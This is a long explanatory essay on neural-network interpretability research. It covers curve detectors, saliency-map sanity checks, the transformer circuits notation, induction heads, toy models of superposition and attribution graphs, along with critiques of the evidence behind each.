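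For *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, using only the method they had read from the diagrams. Its units responded to artificial curves of various radii and orientations in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. This is a demanding test, because a vague or mistaken reading of the weights would probably not have produced a working detector. The result shows that the method is enough to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also do other things, and Olah's team acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

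All this took months, though the team had expected to need a week.

### Qualitative evidence and the signal of structure

Much of the case for curve detectors rests on looking at pictures, which many scientists distrust. Olah and Jermyn's 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* defends the practice. It starts with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of data that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has 11 points. In every set the average x is 9, the average y is 7.5, the standard deviations are about 3.32 and 2.03, and the correlation is about 0.82. The best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x each time. But the graphs look completely different:

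- a loose cloud of points around a rising line
- a smooth curve that rises and then bends down
- ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it
- ten points with the same x and a single point far to the right, which creates the whole correlation

Olah and Jermyn conclude that a summary number hides most of what is in the data, so researchers should rely on one only if they know what it measures. Researchers in mature fields have had time to learn what their standard measures capture, and they have a short list of rival explanations, so they can often use one well-chosen number to decide between two of them. Interpretability researchers often don't know what the possible explanations are. Olah and Jermyn compare their position to that of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the sun's energy, who would never have thought of nuclear reactions.

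Their own team had made this mistake with sparse autoencoders. A common way to limit the number of active features is to penalize the sum of their activations, but two features with activations of 3 and 10 then incur a penalty of 13, mostly because one is large. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a tanh penalty on the same two features is about 2, close to the number of active features. This version looked promising on summary statistics, but when the researchers later inspected the features themselves, they found that the statistics had been misleading.

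Olah and Jermyn think researchers favor summary numbers partly because standard graphs require them. A line plot takes one number per point, and readers in any field can understand it. Researchers who want to inspect thousands of features or weights without summarizing them have to build their own displays, as early chemists made their own glassware. This explains why interpretability researchers put so much effort into interactive figures, even if nobody outside the team uses them.

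But people can see patterns in almost anything, so researchers need a way to tell which are real. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise that can't have come from the measuring method or anything else besides the object being studied. Their examples include the first drawings of cells under a microscope and the diagram of weights between curve detectors. They say such a pattern is convincing even if a researcher picked it from hundreds of dull ones.

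As a rough calculation, suppose a reader accepts a cell in the curve diagram only if all 25 weights have the expected sign, and that in a random network each sign is a coin toss. A cell would then pass by luck with a chance of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. A researcher who searched 100,000 pairs of units would have about a 0.3% chance of finding such a cell.

However, real weights are not independent coin tosses. Voss and colleagues found that expanded weights across several layers usually form smooth shapes, but could not explain why. One tidy shape is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. It is much harder to attribute the way the pattern turns with the units across the whole grid to luck or to the multiplication of weights.

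### Saliency maps that survive randomization

Saliency maps are an example of how a striking picture can get its structure from something other than what it is meant to show. A saliency map is a heat map over an input, usually a photograph, that is supposed to mark the parts that mattered for a network's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much a category's score S changes when each pixel x changes slightly.

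In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change greatly. The gradient map did, and so did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

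Some methods gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, although the signs of the values (for or against the category) no longer had anything to do with the original map. These methods roughly multiply the gradient by the pixels. Take a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 5, 5 and 0, where the two fives belong to the object:

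| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One random gradient | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Another random gradient | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Both products highlight the object, because every other pixel is zero. The signs are reversed, but someone looking at the map would mostly notice the outline.

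Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the labels. Some of the maps still marked the right parts of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for good explanations.

Olah and Jermyn accept that saliency maps can look highly structured, but say that much of the structure comes from the original photograph, so it is not a signal of structure in the network. Researchers would need another argument or experiment to show that the map is informative. This is consistent with their definition, but ruling out every other source of structure is hard, and looking more closely at the map does not help. Adebayo's team needed a randomized network to do this. They also needed numbers, because the pictures still looked alike when the rank correlation between the signed maps had fallen to zero. This is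 the reverse of the tanh penalty case, where inspection revealed that a number was misleading.

The randomization test has limits too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. A method that fails the 2018 test can therefore still be useful on some tasks, but a user needs separate evidence that it works on theirs.

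### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found "active" spots in its brain, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the false positives expected from so many tests. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the study showed why researchers need to correct for multiple tests, though people often misquote it as showing that brain scans are unreliable.

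*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and several methods of finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and reporting how much better the real one does. This needn't take much computation. With B randomized versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions can be enough to get below 0.05 (1/21 is about 0.048).

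Most of the pictures discussed so far can go through this comparison:

| Picture | Result with random weights | What the picture can support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights between curve detectors | The pattern disappears, because the picture shows the weights themselves | Training produced an orderly connection |
| Gradient and GradCAM maps | The map changes | The map depends on what the network learned |
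| Gradient multiplied by the image | The outline remains but the signs change | Little, if someone judges it by eye |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes | Nothing about learning without a further test |
| Lists of a feature's top examples | Labels can score about as well as for a trained model | What the feature responds to, but not that the model learned it |

The curve diagram counts as evidence because it shows the weights without mixing in a photograph. It still depends on the researchers' choice of units and on the computed images that label them. Random weights can't produce the pattern, but that doesn't show whether "curve detector" is the right name for the units.

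Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well, which the 2025 paper describes as the deeper difficulty. Networks often have redundant routes to the same output, and removing one may change nothing because another takes over. The handmade curve circuit's behavior alone can't rule out other explanations, since two circuits with the same behavior may work differently inside. But readers can compare the handmade weights with the real ones, which makes a completely different mechanism unlikely.

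The paper exempts exploratory research meant to suggest hypotheses. Distill's label seems to place the Circuits thread in that category. But Olah's team called the evidence that the units detect curves "quite strong", and a claim like that needs the same tests as any other.

### Turning a picture into a testable claim

A pattern can be real and still matter little to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid graphic can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the graphic represents it faithfully. They advise readers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture seems. They include *Zoom In* among works that rely only on visual or qualitative evidence. This is a little unfair, because *Zoom In* also described tests with artificial and rotated images.

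Their stronger evidence is that, in several studies, removing units that respond selectively to one category of image did no more harm than removing units with no clear meaning. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, and the networks worked about as well, or sometimes better. Researchers who study only the units with clear pictures may therefore be studying the wrong ones. But the experiments were about whole categories such as "dog", and don't show that a network could work without detecting curves.

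Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague for any result to contradict. The opening claim of *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, is about equally vague. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding a few would show little. A more useful prediction is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version is that, if single curve detectors matter, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective it is. If the network instead stores curves across many units, removing the corresponding direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit.

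*Zoom In* meets much of this demand with its own standard, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier interpretability research did, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. To go further, researchers would need units that stay the same across tests, interventions with predictable effects, and a clear statement of what would count as failure. Curve detectors are unusually well suited to this because anyone can draw a curve at a chosen angle and say beforehand which of the ten units should respond. Making such a prediction is harder for a feature that represents an abstract idea in a language model.

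## New notation and toy models in the first Transformer Circuits papers

Readers can see that the weights in the diagram of curve detectors form a curve because each weight in InceptionV1 corresponds to a position in the image. A transformer's weights have no such layout. When several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models, they needed a new notation for what a transformer computes before they could draw much.

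Anthropic's team published the first Transformer Circuits papers on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website that began in December 2021, when Distill was on hiatus. The team explained on the home page that it would previously have submitted its articles to Distill, and that it was now following the example of the researcher David Ha, who simply made websites for research projects. The site kept Distill's page layout and interactive figures.

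The main papers are very long and come with exercises, descriptions of the team's software and other material. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* contains recorded talks, which the team asks viewers to take "with a big grain of salt". Since 2023 the team has posted short updates that it compares to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Researchers can use these updates to publish small checks on their own work. The team had reported that the same text in different languages activates many of the same features. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee later noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text, which might have meant that stray activations were accumulating. In a September 2025 update, Anthropic describes how the two compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were no longer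 on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. Few journals would publish such a short note, but it matters to anyone relying on the original finding.

### Rewriting the equations for attention

The notation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). It mainly concerns attention layers, which move information between tokens in a transformer. Each attention layer contains several heads. At every position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and takes most of its information from those with the largest weights.

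Textbooks describe a head using queries, keys and values. If x_i is the list of numbers in the residual stream at position i, the head computes three shorter lists:

q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i

Multiplying the query at position i by the key at position j gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix:

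h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Elhage and colleagues substitute the definitions of q, k and v into these steps:

score_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

h_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The head's output is the same, but two matrix products, W_QK and W_OV, replace the queries, keys and values. W_QK determines which tokens the head takes information from, and W_OV determines what information it takes from them and what it adds to the residual stream.

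Suppose the residual stream has two numbers per token, and an attention head's W_OV matrix copies the first number into the second place. The head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with the numbers (3, 0) and 0.1 to a token with (1, 5). It therefore adds (0, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = (0, 2.8) to the stream at the current position. This effect is easier to describe using W_OV than using W_O and W_V separately, because doubling every number in W_V and halving every number in W_O would change both matrices without changing what the head does.

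Programmers keep W_V and W_O separate because the two matrices together contain far fewer numbers than their product. If the residual stream has 1,024 numbers and each value vector has 64, the two matrices contain about 131,000 numbers, while their product contains over a million. The usual equations follow this efficient code, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to write a computation is probably not the easiest to understand.

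*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* treats each attention head in a layer as adding separately to the residual stream, whereas the standard description stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Because the layers' outputs are added together, researchers can multiply the weights of one layer by those of a later one to get "virtual weights" between them. In earlier work on an image network, this kind of multiplication required ignoring the step that turns negative sums into zero. Attention heads have no such step between them, so once the attention weights are fixed, the multiplication is exact, apart from a rescaling step that the paper leaves out.

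"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that most of its mathematics was already known, and that Dong and colleagues had derived the same structure for a different purpose. Its achievement was to choose, from several equivalent descriptions, one that made attention heads easier to study. Olah and Carter meant this kind of reworking when they wrote about research distillation.

### From zero layers to two

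Elhage and colleagues apply the notation to very small models, adding one layer at a time. The models have no MLP layers, which process each position separately.

A model with no layers uses one matrix (W_E) to convert the current token into a list of numbers and another (W_U) to convert that list into scores for the next token. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

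Adding one attention layer gives a product that the authors multiply out, in the same way as a(1 + b)c = ac + abc:

W_U (1 + heads) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U (heads) W_E

The first term is the model with no layers. The second is a sum over the heads, where each head's term describes a path from an earlier token to the prediction. Such a head relates an earlier token, the current one and the next. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may make "mind" more likely.

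The notation also explains a kind of mistake these models make. Suppose the same head makes "bay" more likely after "keep … at". W_QK lets both "in" and "at" draw information from "keep", and W_OV makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the information comes from "keep". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports frequent errors of this kind in the weights but does not measure how much harm they do.

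Every number in these tables has a clear meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table for W_OV has 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where someone can know what every entry means without being able to keep the contents in mind.

Most heads in the one-layer model seemed to copy, meaning that a token made itself more likely to appear again. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to summarize this behavior. If a matrix multiplies some combination of tokens by a single number, that number is an eigenvalue, and a positive eigenvalue means the combination raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying.

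"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that the measure is imperfect. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but its first token lowers its own score by 1. The paper also checks the measure against the largest entries in the tables and reports that the two agree.

### An induction head on four tokens

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The paper's best-known discovery is a pair of heads that together continue a repeated sequence. The second-layer head is called an induction head.

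Take the text "cat owl fox cat", where a reader would guess that "owl" comes next. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The residual stream at "owl" then contains both "this token is owl" and "the previous token was cat". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with these notes about previous tokens. With invented scores of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, softmax gives these weights:

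| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Score for current token "cat" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | Start of text | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | owl | Previous token was "cat" | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | fox | Previous token was "owl" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | cat | Previous token was "fox" | 0 | 0.02 |

The head takes nearly all its information from position 2, and its W_OV matrix copies, so it makes "owl" more likely. A single layer could match "cat" with the earlier "cat", but copying from there would only produce "cat" again. The information added by the first layer shifts the match forward by one position.

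Elhage and colleagues let readers discover much of this before explaining it. An interactive figure shows each head's attention on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Readers can isolate a head and point at a token to see where its information comes from. The induction heads stand out because the name "Dursley" spans several tokens and appears more than once.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that one familiar paragraph is weak evidence. It therefore also tests the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and they still find the right positions. Because the tokens are random, the heads could not have relied on which words usually go together. The paper also checks the matrices for matching and copying, which should both have positive eigenvalues if the explanation is right. They do for all the induction heads.

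A follow-up paper in 2022 explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. According to a summary Olah added to the 2021 paper, several other researchers had reproduced the general results on induction heads by February 2023. The existence of induction heads is therefore much better established than the larger claim about in-context learning.

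### A mistake that made a diagram tidier

The 2021 paper includes a diagram of how strongly each first-layer head affects each second-layer head. It showed a single first-layer head connected to the induction heads and no other significant connections. After publication, the team found a bug in the software behind the diagram.

The diagram depends on the Frobenius norm of a product of matrices, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, the software changed the order of multiplication, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then AB contains only zeros and has norm 0, while BA has a single nonzero entry, 1, and has norm 1.

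The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, but it also shows that two of the induction heads depend on another first-layer head, which takes information from the last several tokens. According to Olah, the faulty calculation happened to respond very strongly to the connection the theory predicted and to filter out others. The original diagram therefore looked neat partly because of how the connections were measured, a problem Olah and Jermyn later warned about in their essay on qualitative research.

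The team left the original diagram in place with a warning above it and put the corrected version and an explanation further down, so readers can see exactly what changed. A journal's reviewers would probably have missed the bug unless they had run the code or repeated the calculation, and nothing in the faulty diagram would have prompted them to.

### Five features in two dimensions

The 2021 paper leaves out MLP layers, although they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team had tried to interpret MLP neurons and mostly failed. It suspected superposition was the cause, but superposition is hard to demonstrate in a large model because the model's true features are unknown.

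Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Each feature is a number that is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The toy model has to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a bias, a fixed offset for each feature. With five features and two numbers in h, each column of W can be drawn as an arrow on a page. When the features are often active, the model gives the two most important ones their own directions and drops the rest. When features are rare and equally important, the best solution has all five arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

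The arrows point 72 degrees apart. For arrows of length 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for the two on the far side. Suppose only the first feature is active:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After WᵀW | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
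| After ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU, bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the two large errors and the bias removes the two small ones. The bias also weakens the correct answer, but longer arrows can compensate for this. With arrows about 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45, the output is almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. But an input of 0.5 would then come out as only 0.28. The pentagons in the paper have only a slight bias.

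ReLU makes storing all five features worthwhile by reducing the squared error. If the model kept two features and dropped three, its average error for one fully active feature would be 3/5, or 0.6. A pentagon without ReLU or bias would have a larger error, 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 1.5. With ReLU, the pentagon's error falls to about 0.19.

### What the pentagon drawing leaves out

The drawing makes it easy to see that a network can, surprisingly, store five features in two dimensions, and which of those features will interfere with each other. But the arrows show only W. Storing five features this way also depends on the ReLU, the bias and the rarity of the features, which the drawing doesn't show.

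Rarity matters because the scheme fails badly when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow in the direction of feature 2. Without a bias, the model then returns 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0.19 each for features 1 and 3, which are present. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

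The regular shape also depends on the features being equally common and important. Making one feature rarer moved the other arrows toward it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite arrows and the model dropped the fifth feature. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles or, if there was no room, side by side.

Training did not reliably produce a clean pentagon, so *Toy Models of Superposition* trained each two-dimensional model several times and kept the best result. The drawing therefore shows the best solution found rather than what a typical training run produces. The paper says that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to the toy model.

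### Comments and replications printed with the papers

*Toy Models* includes invited comments from outside researchers, printed below the paper. Distill had also invited outside comments for its discussion articles. People at Redwood Research (an AI safety organization), DeepMind and OpenAI, along with several others, reproduced some of the main results.

The researchers who replicated the results wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, instead of using Anthropic's. Their success is better evidence that readers understood the paper than page views or praise, because someone who had misunderstood the method would probably have got different results. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". But all of the replicators were specialists, so their success is little evidence of how well other readers followed the paper.

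Some commenters also added to the theory. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found a solution the authors had not expected, in which the model may store two common, important features as identical arrows and return their average. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student, explained why the features' shares of the space, as the authors measured them, tend to add up to the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features gets 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 0.4 of a dimension, for a total of 2.

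Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper who had since left Anthropic, tested the idea that features are directions. Other researchers had trained a transformer on legal moves in Othello. They could recover the board position from its activations with a small neural network but not with a linear method, which suggested that the position was not stored as directions. Olah predicted that the model was using different features from the ones they had looked for. Nanda found that it represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and that these features were directions. By changing them, he could also get the model to produce moves that were legal in the altered position. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that features are directions, but it doesn't test whether they form pentagons.

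The authors had already discussed preliminary results with the people they invited, and nobody argued in the comments that the toy model was the wrong thing to study. The replications show that the experiments work as described, but they can't show whether large language models behave the same way, which an unsympathetic reviewer would have questioned.

### Courses, tools and explanations by other people

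According to the 2021 paper's statement of contributions, Nanda made major teaching improvements to Olah's draft, and colleagues tested different ways of explaining the ideas. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls it the coolest paper Nanda has worked on, but still "very long and dense and at times confusing". To make the paper easier to follow, Nanda recorded a three-hour commentary, which also covers the parts Nanda considers a waste of time and those that may not replicate.

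Nanda also discusses the 2021 paper and the follow-up on induction heads in a long interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gathers terms that were scattered across many papers, with the stated aim of resolving some research debt. *Transformer Circuits*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists Callum McDougall's analogy for understanding transformers and Jordan Taylor's system for drawing matrix products as diagrams, both from 2023.

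All this help suggests that the paper left readers with a lot of interpretive labor, and that people expected to use its notation. Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the 2021 paper in a course as the source of the residual stream, W_OV and W_QK, because a common notation gives students one framework for reading other papers. Nanda also created TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting the residual stream and these matrices in many public models. Its design drew on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that the Thread had described.

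*Toy Models* had a more direct effect on research. One way it listed of dealing with superposition was to train a model normally and search for its feature directions afterwards. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried this with a sparse autoencoder. They could check the method on artificial data because, unlike with a real language model, they knew the true features. It recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, but within about a year of their work Anthropic had used the method for its first feature pages.

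Sparse autoencoders in turn led to a clearer version of the 2021 framework. In an update from July 2025, Anthropic published Olah's restatement of it using features instead of eigenvalues. A feature X has related features prev(X), meaning that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which leads the model to output X:

- A copying head turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
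- An induction head at a token with X takes information from a position with prev(X), and its output works like a copying head's.

This is much easier to follow than a plot of eigenvalues, and it shows why they were positive. If each feature mainly promotes its own counterpart, the large numbers in the matrix lie along its diagonal, which makes the eigenvalues positive. The team couldn't have written it this way in 2021 because it couldn't yet extract the features. But the note reports no new experiment, so it improves the explanation without adding evidence for it.

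### Where the simple pictures mislead about large models

The 2021 framework implied that individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, since rotating the whole space would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This was false in practice. The mathematics correctly described the finished network but did not account for its training. In 2023 Anthropic's team provisionally concluded that Adam, a common training algorithm, caused the discrepancy by adjusting each coordinate separately.

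Recent evidence about the pentagon is more indirect. The pentagon's arrows are evenly spread and equally long, and each represents an independent feature. Olah's 2025 restatement instead describes families of related features, whose directions may be transformed copies of one another. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders worked better when training started from real activations instead of random directions. With 524,000 features, about 17% fewer were active at once, and the reconstruction error fell by about 4%. The improvement fits the researchers' intuition that a model's activations are not spread evenly in all directions, but they did not test that intuition separately.

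Large models also differ from the toy model in that their later layers use features for further computation, while the toy model only has to reproduce its input features. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic describes two features that both seem to mean "green" and are active when someone asks Claude the color of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature is connected to features for the color codes used on web pages, and suppressing it when the question is about the code for green changes the answer to the code for blue.

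The researchers found these connections using the 2021 idea of virtual weights, adjusted for how often features are active together. They then asked a language model to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of similar-looking ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 using example passages alone and 0.381 when it also had the connections. Unlike a drawing of arrows, this small test supports the idea that a feature's place in the network carries information its examples lack, though the gain was modest.

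None of this work measured whether the features of a large model form pentagons, but it does give reasons to use the pentagon drawing to illustrate the general idea of superposition and not as a map of a real model.

### Distance from academic language research

The most developed criticism concerns the community around these papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. Strictly, it means finding the causal steps inside a network, and more loosely, any study of a network's insides. It can also refer to work by a particular social group or to the whole field of interpretability.

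They trace the confusion to the move from images to language. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, and in image research the approach was new. But academics who worked on language had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations since at least 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know the other community existed, and when they found out, several complained that it was reinventing their methods.

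The complaint fits the wider community better than it fits the 2021 paper, which discusses earlier work on attention heads at some length and says that most of its mathematics is not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of heads interact. They add that the newer community is responsible for interpretability's popularity.

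They point out a subtler problem in a footnote, which is that popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. This may be partly because of good exposition, since a paper that defines all its terms and supplies exercises is a convenient place to start. Someone who starts there may never learn that older work tested similar ideas or found problems with them.

The web format has advantages over a conventional paper. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, praised two of the Thread's 2025 papers for being readable on a phone, with links to each section and interactive diagrams. Authors can also correct a web page at any time. The October 2025 update on sparse autoencoders has a dated note thanking Lee Sharkey for pointing out Peigné's earlier research on the same idea. The correction took one email or conversation, but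 it relied on chance that an outsider who knew the literature would read the page, whereas a journal editor would have had to find such a person before publication.

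## Attribution graphs: how a tangled computation became a readable figure

Anthropic's team presented its attribution graphs in two papers on 27 March 2025. The graphs show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The papers' introductory example is the Dallas question that Amodei also used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or might use two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The published figure shows the two-fact route with six labeled boxes and some arrows, although more than 2,000 features were probably active on the prompt.

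### One result at several levels of detail

The team divided the explanation across several publications. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to ten behaviors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with much less mathematics. Links beside the figures open the interface that the researchers themselves use to explore graphs. The researchers warn that the interface takes time to learn, and say that readers can follow the paper without it.

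Anthropic's post for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, covers most of the case studies in a few paragraphs each, and there is also a two-minute video. In a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of the methods paper, said that this arrangement, from general to detailed, suits the research because it is complicated.

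### Replacing neurons with readable features

To avoid drawing neurons with several unrelated meanings, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's MLP layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. At layer l, it turns the residual stream x_l into a list of feature activations:

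a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. Features from this layer and all earlier ones then add up to a prediction of the MLP layer's output:

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Training adjusts the matrices E and D. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its predicted outputs have a normalized error of about 22%. When the team replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in half the test cases. The test was demanding because the team chose cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

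To study one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to the copy to correct everything it got wrong. They also fix its attention weights at the original model's values. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it.

The cross-layer design may also make graphs simpler than the computation they describe. For an analogy about countries and their capitals, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer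 graph cannot show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is easier to read partly because it misrepresents the mechanism.

### Measuring influence

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the weight between them, added up over every direct route. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a Texas feature, it contributes 1.2.

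Features also act through other features. To include these longer routes, the researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If M is the matrix of scaled contributions, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 0.4 of its input from "say Austin" features, 0.3 from Texas features and the rest from elsewhere. If the "say Austin" features get half of their own input from Texas, the influence of Texas on the answer is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If Dallas supplies 0.8 of the input to Texas and 0.2 of the input to "say Austin", its influence on the answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48. The second term, 0.08, comes from a path that bypasses Texas. These numbers are invented, but the real graph also has such a path.

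A computer does this step using rules the researchers chose, and some information is lost. The ranking ignores signs, so a feature that works against the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. It also leaves out inactive features, including those that mattered because something had switched them off.

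### Pruning the graph

The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at the average rate more than 2,000 features would be active, with far more connections between them. A program ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer and keeps those that account for roughly 80% of that influence, then prunes the connections in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep the graphs a manageable size.

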